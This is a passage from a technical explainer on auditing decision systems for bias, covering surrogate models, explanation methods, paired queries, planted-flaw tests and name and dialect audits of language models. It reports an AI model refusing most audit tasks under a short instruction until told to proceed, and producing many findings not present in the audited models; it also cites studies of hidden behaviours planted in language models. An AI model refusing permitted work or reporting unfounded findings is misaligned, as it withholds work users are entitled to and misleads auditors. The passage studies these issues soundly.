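Ribeiro and colleagues themselves warned that a surrogate can be faithful around one case and wrong about the system as a whole, because an input that matters in one case may not matter in another. They proposed an algorithm that gives a wider view by picking a varied, representative set of cases to explain, but many people pick cases by hand. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of about 300 papers proposing explanation methods, a third of which supported their method only with anecdotes.

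Random selection gives a more representative picture but easily misses rare rules. The lender's rule against newcomers decided only 1% of cases, so an auditor who explains 20 random decisions has just an 18% chance of including one of those cases.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what anyone can safely infer about other cases from explanations of single decisions. They compare all the systems that would have made the known decision with those that would also have produced the same explanation. If both sets allow the same patterns of decisions on other people, the explanation adds no information about those people. They prove that this happens with SHAP when the system may be a decision tree of any depth, and with several other methods when the system may be similarly complex. The result holds for any finite number of explanations.

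The proof covers only what an auditor can conclude with certainty. If a hundred explanations all attribute the decision to postcode, it may still be likely that postcode matters, and Günther and colleagues leave such arguments from probability to future work. They also show that SHAP values do rule out some behaviour if the auditor knows an upper limit on the tree's depth. An auditor who can't see the system could at least ask the vendor to state such a limit in writing.

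### How many explained decisions an outsider needs

Sometimes the vendor supplies the explanations, and the auditor has to find out whether they are true. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, consider a company that gives each job applicant a decision and an explanation. A regulator or a group of applicants pools the decisions and explanations and checks them against one another, but can't submit cases of its own.

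An explanation of a single decision can consist of a region around the applicant and a simple rule that should reproduce the system's decisions there. The auditor can test the rule only on other applicants who fall inside the region. If the region contains 1% of the population, 2,000 pooled decisions provide about 20 people to test the rule on. If it contains 0.01%, the auditor needs 200,000 decisions to get about 20.

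Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that no clever method gets around this. The auditor wants to estimate the share of explanations that are bad, meaning that the rule is wrong for more than a share γ of the people in its region. Let λ be the share of the population in the smallest region. For any method, there are a system and a set of explanations on which it has at least a one-in-three chance of a wrong estimate, unless the number of decisions is roughly in proportion to 1/λ. They also describe a method that succeeds with a number of decisions on the order of

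$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\varepsilon_1^2}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here ε₁ is the tolerance on γ, as a fraction of it, and ε₂ is the tolerance on the estimated share. Shrinking the regions to a tenth of their size makes the second term ten times larger.

Explanations of single decisions by complex systems tend to apply only to small regions, because a simple rule is accurate only for cases close to the one it explains. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* gives an example in which people are spread over three thin, nested shells and the system treats the middle shell differently from the other two. Any straight-line rule for someone on the outer shell either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs. With 10 inputs, that limit is one person in 19,683, and with 20 it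 is fewer than one in a billion.

The shells were chosen to be a hard case, and the general proof also concerns the worst case. Rules that use only a few inputs can cover far more people. The Anchors rules that State and colleagues fitted to census data applied to about a fifth of people on average, so 100 decisions would provide about 20 people to test a typical rule. The result also doesn't apply to SHAP, whose explanations don't define a region, or to an auditor who can submit as many cases from a region to the system as they like.

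Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that applicants can't verify explanations of complex systems by pooling the ones they receive, and that only a third party with more access could. Even an explanation that passes their test, by matching every decision in its region, can attribute those decisions to the wrong input.

### Scoring explanations with AXE

Rawal and colleagues' method, AXE, uses only data about real people to check an explanation. The auditor takes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, finds the people in the file who are most similar to the applicant on those inputs alone, and uses the system's decisions about them to predict its decision about the applicant. The auditor repeats this for everyone in the file, and AXE's score is the share of decisions predicted correctly. If the explanation identifies the inputs that drive the decision, the system should have made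 similar decisions about people who are similar on those inputs.

Rawal and colleagues used AXE to compare four explanations of a neural network's decision to class one patient as diabetic, based on each explanation's top four inputs and the five nearest patients. SHAP's inputs scored 1.0, meaning that the network had classed all five neighbours as diabetic too. LIME's scored 0.6. LIME also counted body mass index towards diabetes, while SHAP counted it against. AXE can't settle that disagreement because it ignores the sign of each contribution and uses only the size. In a discrimination audit, it would therefore give an explanation the same score whether women lost or gained points under it.

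The main test used ten models that based decisions about real people on race or sex alone but behaved differently on generated variations. The data covered credit, reoffending and crime rates in communities. Rawal and colleagues wrote the competing explanations by hand, each naming a single input. AXE scored the explanations naming race or sex between 0.96 and 1.00 and those naming decoy inputs between 0.68 and 0.77, so it picked the right one all ten times. Of two older measures, which are based on changing an input and observing the output, one failed three of the ten tests and the other failed seven. Both rely on the same kind of generated cases as LIME and SHAP.

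This is good evidence that AXE is unaffected by how a system treats invented cases, since it never uses any. But the test made the bias easy to detect, because race or sex determined the decisions almost completely and that one input was enough to predict them. In a real lending system, income and debts would predict most decisions, and an explanation that named them but left out a 10-point penalty for women would score well. The score is also an average, so, like overall fidelity, it is high for almost any explanation when nearly everyone gets the same decision.

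AXE also assumes that the inputs that best predict a decision are the ones the system uses. If two inputs always match, AXE gives an explanation that names one the same score as an explanation that names the other.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, present the same ten tests again and apply them to the problem of models that make the same decisions in different ways. They fairly criticize measures that compare every explanation with one fixed ideal. Two linear models, one with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the other with 0.5 and 0.3, rank their inputs in the same order, so a measure based on that order doesn't distinguish them. Their claim that AXE can determine when a model uses protected attributes is too strong, because AXE can't distinguish race from a perfect proxy for it.

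### Finding a case to test

Local explanations are most useful to an auditor as a source of suspicions to check. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of new messages from the same collection. LIME's explanation of one message gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The researchers confirmed the problem by checking the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

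An auditor is more likely to find such a case by choosing from those that a global surrogate gets wrong. In the lender's file, those are the 90 newcomers whom the points table approved and the system refused. Explaining five of these refusals with LIME would take 25,000 queries, and each explanation would probably give weight to postcode and time at the address. The auditor would then have a specific suspicion, and could test it by resubmitting those applications with a different postcode and by tallying the lender's decisions on every newcomer in the file.

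## Checking the findings on the system itself

An auditor who suspects the lender's system of a rule against newcomers can look for it in past decisions before sending any queries. Suppose the 9,000 applicants in the file divide like this:

| Approved | Suspect postcodes | Other postcodes |
|---|---|---|
| New to the address | 0 of 150 (0%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |
| Settled | 450 of 750 (60%) | 4,950 of 7,100 (70%) |

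The system refused all 150 newcomers in the suspect postcodes, but approved 60% of newcomers elsewhere and 60% of settled applicants in the same postcodes. The points table would have approved 90 of the 150. Because the auditor observed the refusals in the system itself, the finding no longer depends on the surrogate.

### Counting decisions by group

A count like this doesn't reveal the cause. The 150 newcomers may have had unusually large debts, for example. It also covers only the groups the auditor thought to compare. If 72 of the 90 affected newcomers belong to an ethnic minority with 1,800 applicants, the rule lowers that minority's approval rate by 4 percentage points and everyone else's by 0.25. An auditor who compared only ethnic groups would see a modest gap that differences in income might well explain. Opposite effects within a group can also cancel out and leave no gap.

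The measured gap in approval rates between groups depends on which applicants the auditor samples. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove their result about mismatched populations with a hypothetical system that ignores group membership for some applicants and decides solely by it for the rest. The gap equals the share of applicants who are judged by group membership, so the same system shows no gap in a sample with none of these applicants and a gap of 50 percentage points in a sample where they make up half.

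The result of a price comparison can depend on the details of the statistical test. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) examines quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. At every insurer, quotes were higher in minority zip codes than in white zip codes of comparable risk, by 34 to 158 dollars a year. A further test, for discrimination through proxies, flagged none of the 34 companies when it used the standard formula. With a corrected formula, the result was statistically significant for all 34, and for 16 of them it also exceeded the study's threshold for size. The data describe zip codes rather than drivers, and the protected attributes are estimates, so the study offers these results only as an illustration of its method. They are still a good reason to choose the formula, and the smallest difference that matters, before anyone has seen the prices.

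### Sending pairs of cases

To find out whether the postcode caused the refusals, the auditor resubmits each refused newcomer's application with a different postcode and everything else unchanged. If the score rises from 40 to 70, only the postcode can be responsible. The suspected rule depends on two inputs, so describing it for one applicant takes four queries:

| Score | Suspect postcode | Other postcode |
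|---|---|---|
| New to the address | 40 | 70 |
| Settled | 74 | 74 |

The effect of the combination is what remains after subtracting the separate effects:

$$f(\text{new, suspect})-f(\text{new, other})-f(\text{settled, suspect})+f(\text{settled, other})=40-70-74+74=-30$$

Being new lowers an applicant's score by 4 points in any postcode, and by another 30 in a suspect postcode. If the auditor had switched postcodes only for settled applicants, no score would have changed.

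Pairs that show no change are weak evidence against a hidden rule unless they start from applicants the rule is likely to affect. If a rule affects 1% of applicants, 100 pairs built from random applicants have a 37% chance of missing it, and 300 pairs have a 5% chance. If none of n random pairs shows a change, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the tested change affects fewer than about 3/n of applicants.

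Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, turns such pairs into a test of every decision in a file. The method replaces an applicant's protected attributes and known proxies with the advantaged group's values, which gives a second version x′, and calculates

$$\Delta(x)=f(x)-f(x')$$

The auditor flags a decision if f(x) and f(x′) fall on different sides of the cut-off. Checking the lender's 9,000 applicants would take 18,000 queries. Anyone can verify a flag by resubmitting the two applications, so it can't be an artefact of a surrogate. But the method detects only the proxies on the auditor's list. When Barach corrected the flagged decisions, the ratio between the groups' approval rates improved but did not reach parity, because inputs that counted as merit still carried information about the groups.

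The same study gives reason not to use explanations to pick out biased decisions. On census data, Barach scored each decision by the share of its explanation that came from protected inputs. The probability that this score ranked a random changed decision above a random unchanged one was 0.265, worse than the 0.5 expected from random ranking. A small share can change the outcome for a borderline applicant, while even a large one makes no difference to an applicant far below the cut-off. Ranking by the size of Δ gave 0.963, but the comparison favours Δ because Δ and the flag for a changed decision come from the same two queries. The advantaged group's reported average Δ of +7.5 points is also puzzling, because replacing protected inputs with the advantaged values should hardly change the scores of people who already have them. The calculation may have used a different baseline from the one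 described, and anyone using the method should check this.

Auditors have used paired queries to test real companies. *Testing software for non-discrimination* (2025) describes a 2021 audit of Italian car insurance quotes in which drivers born in Laos faced prices up to €1,000 higher than drivers with similar profiles from Milan. Profiles that the comparison website labelled risky also received fewer quotes, which an auditor who compares only prices would miss. The website also tailors its offers, so a gap found there could come from the insurer or from the site.

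Deciding what counts as "the same applicant" is harder when the auditor changes sex than when the auditor changes postcode. Suppose the lender's system ignores sex and adds 1 point for every €1,000 of income, and women earn €4,000 less than men on average. If the auditor changes only the applicant's sex, the score stays the same, but if the auditor also changes income by the average difference, the score moves by 4 points. The first comparison tests whether the system uses sex directly, while the second includes the effect of sex through income.

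*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) shows that the choice of comparison can determine whether an audit finds anything. In one test, the researchers looked for women whom a system had approved but whose male counterparts it would refuse. Methods that generated a male counterpart by adjusting the inputs that depend on gender found no such cases, because in those data the adjustments could only improve a woman's application. A more traditional comparison with similar people did find some.

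If the system never receives a protected attribute, the auditor cannot change it directly and must use proxies. Even when the system does receive the attribute, changing it alone may not reveal bias. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) cites evidence that a model can look unbiased when testers change explicit gender words but still respond to other words that imply gender.

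### Searching the residuals

Paired queries can only test a bias that someone already suspects. To find possible biases to test, an auditor can search the surrogate's errors, or residuals, for groups in which they are consistently high or low. *Multiaccuracy* (2018) does this with a classifier's errors about real outcomes by training a second model to predict them. If the second model succeeds, the errors have a pattern. An auditor using a surrogate can apply the same method by replacing the real outcome with the surrogate's output.

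The search can grow a decision tree on the residuals or try every combination of conditions. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, one, two or three conditions can define 9,920 groups. If the residuals were pure noise, about 500 of those groups would still appear statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so it makes sense to search one half of the file and test the groups found there on the other half.

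Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tried both kinds of search on a small neural network they had trained on invented patients with bleeding around the brain. The training records missed some deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen when families take dying relatives home. These women made up about 4% of patients, and the network underestimated their log-odds of death by 1.60.

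A three-level tree missed the women and instead selected patients with an extreme laboratory value. Trees can miss a group when the conditions that define it matter only in combination. A search through every combination of up to three yes-or-no conditions, plus an optional age limit, found the group in under a second. But it set the age limit at 70, so only 53% of the people in either the reported or the true group were in both. Neither method raised a false alarm on a network trained on correct records. Liu and Yang note that they knew the form of the planted flaw when they designed the search, which gave it an advantage.

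GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, was given the same task. It designed its own search and, using only the network's predictions, identified exactly the right group in all three runs. It raised no false alarms in three such runs on the unbiased network. Weaker models did worse, even with access to the network's weights. Two wrongly put the age limit at 70, and a third missed the group.

The script searched the same population of invented patients that GPT-6 Astra had used to fit its additive surrogate, in which every yes-or-no input was equally likely to be yes or no. This was a good choice because, if ages are spread evenly from 18 to 90, women farmers over 65 make up about 9% of these patients, more than twice their real share. An auditor who can query the lender's system can oversample newcomers in the same way.

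The surrogate absorbs part of a group's penalty, so the average residual understates the penalty. In the earlier example, the system takes 10 points off group members in one district, but the linear surrogate takes off only 5.5, leaving an average residual of −4.5. Liu and Yang noticed this problem while preparing their study of stroke models and changed their measure. They added a yes-or-no column for the suspected group to the surrogate, refitted it and read the new coefficient. In the example, that coefficient is −10 points, the true penalty.

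Residuals can't reveal a bias that the surrogate reproduces. If the system and the points table both take 10 points off for a postcode, the residual is zero and the auditor has to find the bias by reading the table. A large residual doesn't prove unfairness either, since the surrogate may not be flexible enough to fit a legitimate effect of income. The choice of search method also matters. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) notes that two well-known methods for finding badly served groups were designed as part of a process for correcting a classifier. That correction doesn't necessarily require identifying the affected group as precisely as an audit does.

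### Planting a known flaw

If a search finds nothing, the system may be free of that kind of bias, or the search may be unable to detect it. To learn how likely the second explanation is, the auditor can plant a bias of known size and repeat the whole audit. This doesn't require the vendor's code, because the auditor can add the flaw to the outputs:

$$f'(x)=f(x)+\delta(x)$$

An auditor with a fixed file might subtract 10 points from the recorded scores of one ethnic group in one district, then fit the surrogate again.

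Liu and Yang's stroke study is the most thorough test of this kind on models trained on real patients. They used the International Stroke Trial, with 19,435 patients in 36 countries, and 25 facts recorded when each patient joined. They trained four kinds of model to predict death within six months and the same four to predict death or dependency at six months. From each of these eight clean models they made three flawed copies, one for each kind of flaw:

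- An underestimated group: the copy subtracts 1.0 from the log-odds of a bad outcome for patients who meet two or three conditions. These groups held between 6% and 13% of patients.
- A reversed risk factor: the copy treats something that is known to raise the risk as if it lowered it.
- An implausible step: the copy adds or subtracts 1.0 above an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke.

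For a reversal, let x₀ be the same patient without the risk factor (or, for age, at the median age). Setting δ(x) = −2[f(x) − f(x₀)] gives

$$f'(x)=f(x_0)-\big[f(x)-f(x_0)\big]$$

so a factor that used to add 0.29 now subtracts 0.29.

GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which had a flaw. It could run code and get predictions but could not see inside the models. Its instructions were to look for problems of exactly these three kinds, with no mention that flaws had been planted. A program judged the answers by rules that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Before the first run, they found that the tool's error messages exposed the code that added the flaw, and they removed that code from the messages. Checking for such leaks is worthwhile in any study that plants flaws.

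### How faithful the written surrogates were

Each run had to produce a surrogate made of straight lines, bends and products of two inputs. Liu and Yang compared these with an analyst's surrogate, which had 42 terms and was mostly additive:

| Audited model | R squared, GPT-6 Astra | R squared, analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Additive model with some pairs of inputs | 0.990 | 0.973 |
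| Boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 |
| All 32 models | 0.976 | 0.959 |

GPT-6 Astra's surrogates were closer to the audited model in 28 of 32 cases, but they had a median of 128 terms, including about 25 products. Formulas this long are too complex for a person to understand quickly, though a program can still check them.

Liu and Yang plot the fit for each model but don't give separate averages for clean and flawed copies. The logistic regressions still show how little a planted flaw can reduce fidelity. The analyst's surrogate contained the same kinds of terms as those models, so it should reproduce the clean ones almost perfectly. Its fit across the eight ranged from 0.968 to 1.000, so the flaws reduced fidelity by about 0.03 at most, although some of them changed patients' odds by a factor of 2.7.

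Reversing a risk factor in the audited model may not reduce the surrogate's fidelity. If the model is additive in that factor, it remains additive after the reversal, and the surrogate reproduces the effect with a coefficient of the opposite sign. Neither fidelity nor a residual search would reveal the error, so someone has to read the coefficient and know that it should be positive.

The quality of surrogates written by a language model also depends on whether the model can run code. In their simulated study, Liu and Yang asked GPT-6 Astra to describe networks with 3,457 weights. When it could only read the weights, R squared ranged from −0.54 to 0.90. In the failed runs, it worked out how the network behaved around one typical patient and applied that to everyone, in effect using a local surrogate as a global one. When it had a tool for running code, R squared ranged from 0.92 to 0.96,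 whether or not the tool also gave access to the weights. A vendor could therefore allow an audit like this without handing over its model.

The instructions also mattered. GPT-6 Astra declined 17 of 21 audits and repairs when it had no tool and only a one-sentence instruction. Its stated reason was often that nobody can tell whether a group's predicted risk is too low without a reference to compare it with, which is true for human auditors too. The refusals stopped when Liu and Yang told the model to choose a defensible reference, name it and continue.

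### Which flaws the audit found

In the stroke study, GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on the same model always agreed, so this amounts to 23 successes in 24 trials, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for this task found all 24 flaws. They knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote it, and they gave it a list of ten established risk factors with the correct direction of each one's effect, whereas GPT-6 Astra had to supply that medical knowledge itself.

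All three failures involved the same reversal, in which the effect of visuospatial disorder (difficulty judging where things are) was flipped in a logistic regression that predicted death. It was the weakest factor that Liu and Yang reversed, with an average effect of 0.29 before the reversal, compared with 0.44 to 1.75 for the others. A modest negative coefficient is easy to overlook in a model with many related symptoms, because correlated inputs often produce coefficients with unexpected signs.

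Size may not be the whole explanation. All three runs found the reversal of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, although it changed the log-odds of the affected patients by an average of 0.63, hardly more than the 0.58 for visuospatial disorder. The two flaws were in different kinds of model, and the danger of atrial fibrillation may be better known. The lender's equivalent of the script's list would be a list, written before the audit, of inputs that should never lower a score.

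The audit also produced many reports of problems that nobody had planted. A program checked 1,089 reports against the models, including those that named a planted flaw, and a step or a group's departure had to reach 0.25 in log-odds to pass:

| Reported problem | Checked | Passed | Smaller, or true only for some patients | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 459 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 29 | 62 |
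| Group | 55 | 34 | 3 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 491 | 164 |

Sixty percent of the findings failed the check, but only 15% described something the program could not find in the model. Most of the other failures described small steps (median size 0.15) in tree-based models. These steps were real features of the models, though many were too small to matter.

Reports of a wrong direction were much less reliable than the total suggests. At least 21 of the 22 that passed were planted reversals, one for each run that found one. Of the other 92 reports, at most one passed. If a language model reports that an input works in the wrong direction, an auditor should treat the report as a hypothesis to test on the system.

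### Why clean models drew more reports

GPT-6 Astra reported an average of 17.3 problems for a clean model and 10.0 for a flawed one. The average also varied by kind of model, from 1.5 reports per run for logistic regressions to 22.5 for the additive models with pairs, which have steps by construction. But every kind had one clean model for every three flawed copies, so the mix of models can't explain the gap between clean and flawed models.

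A more likely reason is that small irregularities seem not worth listing beside a large flaw but are the most noticeable thing in a clean model. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted flaw came first in the list, and half of those lists had four items or fewer. In 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem. The first item passed the check in 6 of those runs, and in 11 it was not in the model at all. The number of reported problems therefore doesn't measure how biased a system is, and the first item on a list may be false.

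The 96% success rate applies to large flaws of three kinds named in the prompt. The study also used only one dataset, which is public, so the language model may have known its results. The script had an even greater advantage because its authors knew which flaws they had planted. Neither result is much evidence about how well a search would find a flaw of a fourth kind. A search that finds nothing is evidence mainly against the kinds of flaw its designers had in mind. For an audit of the lender, the practical rule is to use a surrogate to identify possible flaws and then test them by querying the system, whether an analyst or a language model wrote the surrogate.

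### What other planted-flaw tests found

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted misleading signals in training data and tested whether three types of explanation could detect them. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not know which signal to look for, and some pointed to signals that the model did not use.

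Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, tested an auditor without telling it what kind of flaw to expect. Their small networks used four written rules to decide whether a radiotherapy plan could go to an automated system or needed a physicist. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks by reading the weights. It cleared only two of five healthy networks without the researchers forcing an answer, and this result matters more for an auditor whose client wants to hear that nothing is wrong.

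Narrow flaws were hard to find. In three networks, Nusrat and Nusrat had planted a rule that ignored a missing part of the plan if the target's volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. Inspecting the weights revealed the rule in one network, and an audit of up to 150 queries revealed it in one other. About one in 400 of their evenly spread test requests had both a missing part and a volume in that range, so 150 random queries would have had only a 31% chance of including one. Comparing the networks' decisions with the written rules on about 400,000 requests separated every flawed network from the healthy ones in under a second. An auditor who can get the lender's loan policy in writing should run the same comparison.

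The first networks also had an unintended flaw. They sent the automated system about a quarter of the plans whose only fault was a missing part. The language model found the planted flaw in these networks but did not report the unintended one.

An auditor who finds one problem may stop looking for others. This seems to have happened in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025), where an agent audited image-recognition models and tested its own conclusions on new images. Of five models that needed two features together, such as a wooden bench on a beach, the agent identified both features in four. When either feature was enough, it identified both in only one of five models, and Li and colleagues suspect that it stopped after finding the first. An auditor who finds the rule against newcomers should therefore add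 it to the surrogate and search the residuals again.

Auditors need more queries for rules with more conditions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten inputs using hidden rules. For models trained without explanations, an auditor that saw ten random decisions could predict 94% of further decisions when the rule used one input. The figure fell to 84%, 65% and 57% for rules that used two, three and four inputs. Guessing would get about half right. A rule that uses four inputs has 16 branches, so ten queries can't cover them all.

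Whether an audit finds a planted flaw also depends on who planted it and how. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases about patients' race, gender and age in 163 medical language models. Their auditing agent found the race bias most often and the age bias least often, and the amount of evidence uncovered varied with how well the model had kept its original abilities. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an agent looked for hidden behaviours in 56 language models. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best tool. The tool helped far more with models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions than with those that had learned it from examples. Success rates on planted flaws may therefore not carry over to biases that a system picked up by itself.

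An auditor of the lender can reduce this problem by making the planted flaws resemble the suspected ones. A colleague might prepare 20 copies of the file, leave five unaltered, and plant penalties of 2, 5, 10 and 20 points in the rest, for groups that make up between 1% and 10% of applicants. Some penalties should depend on two or three inputs together. The auditor then runs the same search on every copy without knowing which is which. From the results, the client can learn how small a penalty the audit could detect, for how small a group, and how often it flagged an unaltered copy.

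## When the audited system is a language model

An employer that screens applicants with a language model sends it whole CVs, so the auditor has no ready-made columns for a surrogate. Someone has to decide which features of the text to record, such as years of experience or the sex that the name suggests. The surrogate then gives the same output for any two CVs that share those features, however differently their authors wrote them. If φ(x) stands for the recorded features of a text x, even the most flexible surrogate built on them has an R squared of at most

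$$R^2_{\max}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(x)\mid \varphi(x))\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

The numerator measures how much the outputs vary among texts that have identical entries in the auditor's file. Some of that variation may be random, because a language model can give different answers to the same text. The auditor can measure this randomness by submitting a few hundred CVs twice. Any remaining variation comes from features the auditor didn't record.

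### A regression on race, sex and experience

Suppose the auditor takes 1,000 CVs without names and makes four versions of each, which differ only in the name at the top. The model invites this many applicants to an interview:

| | Men's names | Women's names |
|---|---|---|
| White names | 580 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |
| Black names | 600 of 1,000 | 620 of 1,000 |

The auditor codes an invitation as 1 and a refusal as 0, and fits the surrogate

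$$g = b_0 + b_1\,\text{Black} + b_2\,\text{woman} + b_3\,\text{years of experience}$$

Both b₁ and b₂ are 0.02, so a Black name and a woman's name each raise the chance of an invitation by 2 percentage points. Every CV appears once in each version, so race and sex are unrelated to experience and everything else in the text. These two coefficients therefore measure the effect of changing the name, which no surrogate fitted to real applications could establish. The coefficient for experience is harder to interpret, because people with longer careers also tend to have more senior job titles.

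Race accounts for only 0.04% of the variance in these decisions, so leaving it out would hardly change the surrogate's fidelity. An ordinary regression could also miss the effect because it treats the 4,000 decisions as unrelated. The standard error of its race coefficient is about 1.5 points, so an effect of 2 points is not statistically significant. Comparing two versions of the same CV is much more precise, because most CVs get the same decision under either name. If the decisions differ in 5.8% of pairs, the share that Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) found for GPT-3.5 in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, the standard error is about 0.5 points. The auditor can get the same precision from a regression by giving each CV its own constant, but the regression can then no longer estimate the experience coefficient, because experience is the same in both versions of a CV.

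Gao and colleagues tested 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They used about 6,000 real US job postings and wrote four pairs of profiles for each, identical except for a distinctively Black or white name. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, approved white names for a phone interview 2.12 percentage points more often. The 13 newer models showed either no clear gap or a preference for Black names, which reached 3.01 points in Llama-3.1-8B. Most also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex. An employer that switches models therefore needs a new audit, because even the direction of the bias may change.

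The average gap can be much smaller than the effect of the names. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two profiles different answers in 15% of pairs, with about 9% favouring the Black name and 6% the white one. The regression would show only the 3-point difference. Some of the other reversals may be random, and some may come from what particular names suggest about age or social class, which a column for race doesn't record.

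*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in nearly a million CV summaries written by four models. The facts in the summaries hardly varied with the applicant's name, but the evaluative wording did, mostly at the extremes. When another language model made hiring decisions from such summaries, changing the name sometimes changed the decision, but in both directions rather than consistently against one group. An auditor should therefore report how often the decision changes when the name is changed, and how often it changes when the same CV is submitted twice.

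### What a change of name leaves out

A CV can indicate an applicant's sex through more than a name. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs with the same work history, education and skills. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptions such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. Five language models, told to act as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert, estimated a salary for each version. The male versions got higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

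Keita and colleagues then varied the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns on 300 of the CVs, using four models. The descriptions associated with men raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and instructions, but a man's name, title and pronouns did so in only four. In those four, the name, title and pronouns accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

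Adding a column for the descriptions to a surrogate would shrink the coefficient for sex, as adding postcode did in the lending example. Someone would still have to judge whether an employer is justified in paying a technical lead more than a people manager. The experiment also doesn't show how large the gap would be among real applicants, because the researchers chose the descriptions to fit stereotypes. The models tested included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are years old. The results don't contradict the preference for women that Gao and colleagues found in newer models, because one study measured salaries and the other measured invitations, and the two signalled sex in different ways.

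An audit that changes only the applicant's name can't reveal a penalty for the applicant's wording. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, had seven models score interview answers that had the same content but sounded more or less confident. Confident answers averaged 3.28 out of 5. Answers with hedges such as "I think" and "perhaps" averaged 2.61, which is 20% lower. (The published figure, 25.6%, appears to be the difference divided by the lower score.) The study cites research in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words in interviews and men used 20.3. Because this difference is small, the penalty probably adds little to the average gap between the sexes, but it could hurt a candidate of either sex who hedges a lot.

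### Dialect

The best-known evidence of a penalty for wording comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They paired each of 2,019 tweets in African American English with a translation into standard American English. Without mentioning race, they asked 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, about the person who had written each text. They repeated the test with unpaired tweets because speakers of different dialects may also write about different subjects.

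The adjectives that GPT-4 associated most strongly with the dialect included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked it about African Americans directly, the top adjectives included "passionate", "intelligent" and "brilliant". An auditor who recorded only whether a text stated the person's race could easily have concluded that the model was favourable to Black people.

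Hofmann and colleagues also gave the models imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. In murder cases, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English. The results show that wording alone changed the models' decisions, but they can't show what would happen in a real court, where there would be other evidence.

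An auditor could add columns for features of the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues tested features such as "ain't" and "finna" (about to) one at a time and found that each evoked the stereotypes, some much more strongly than others. Texts with more of these features had stronger effects. But the auditor has to suspect that the dialect matters and know it well enough to list its features.

More recent models show similar biases. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, on seven dialects. All ten associated dialect writers with negative traits and showed bias in decisions such as which of two writers should apply to be a psychiatrist and which a farmworker. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested three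 models on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets, having them rate each text on 12 traits. The bias against African American English was mostly small to moderate when a model rated one text at a time, and larger when it rated both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by 52%. An audit that submits CVs one by one may therefore understate the bias of a system that ranks applicants against each other.

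Both studies found that naming the dialect could make the bias worse, although in Kondapally and colleagues' tests this happened mainly in side-by-side comparisons. They present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' earlier finding that models are less biased when the group is explicit. But Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group, while the later studies named a dialect. Developers may have trained their models to avoid negative statements about racial groups but not about dialects. An auditor should test both kinds of label, and the dialect without any label.

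### The rest of the prompt

A language model's output also depends on the employer's instructions. If these are the same for every CV in the audit sample, the surrogate can't include them as a variable, and its race coefficient applies only under those instructions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) shows how much this can matter. The study used real information technology CVs and varied the names. All its prompts warned the model against discrimination, and with short, simple prompts the gaps in interview rates were close to zero.

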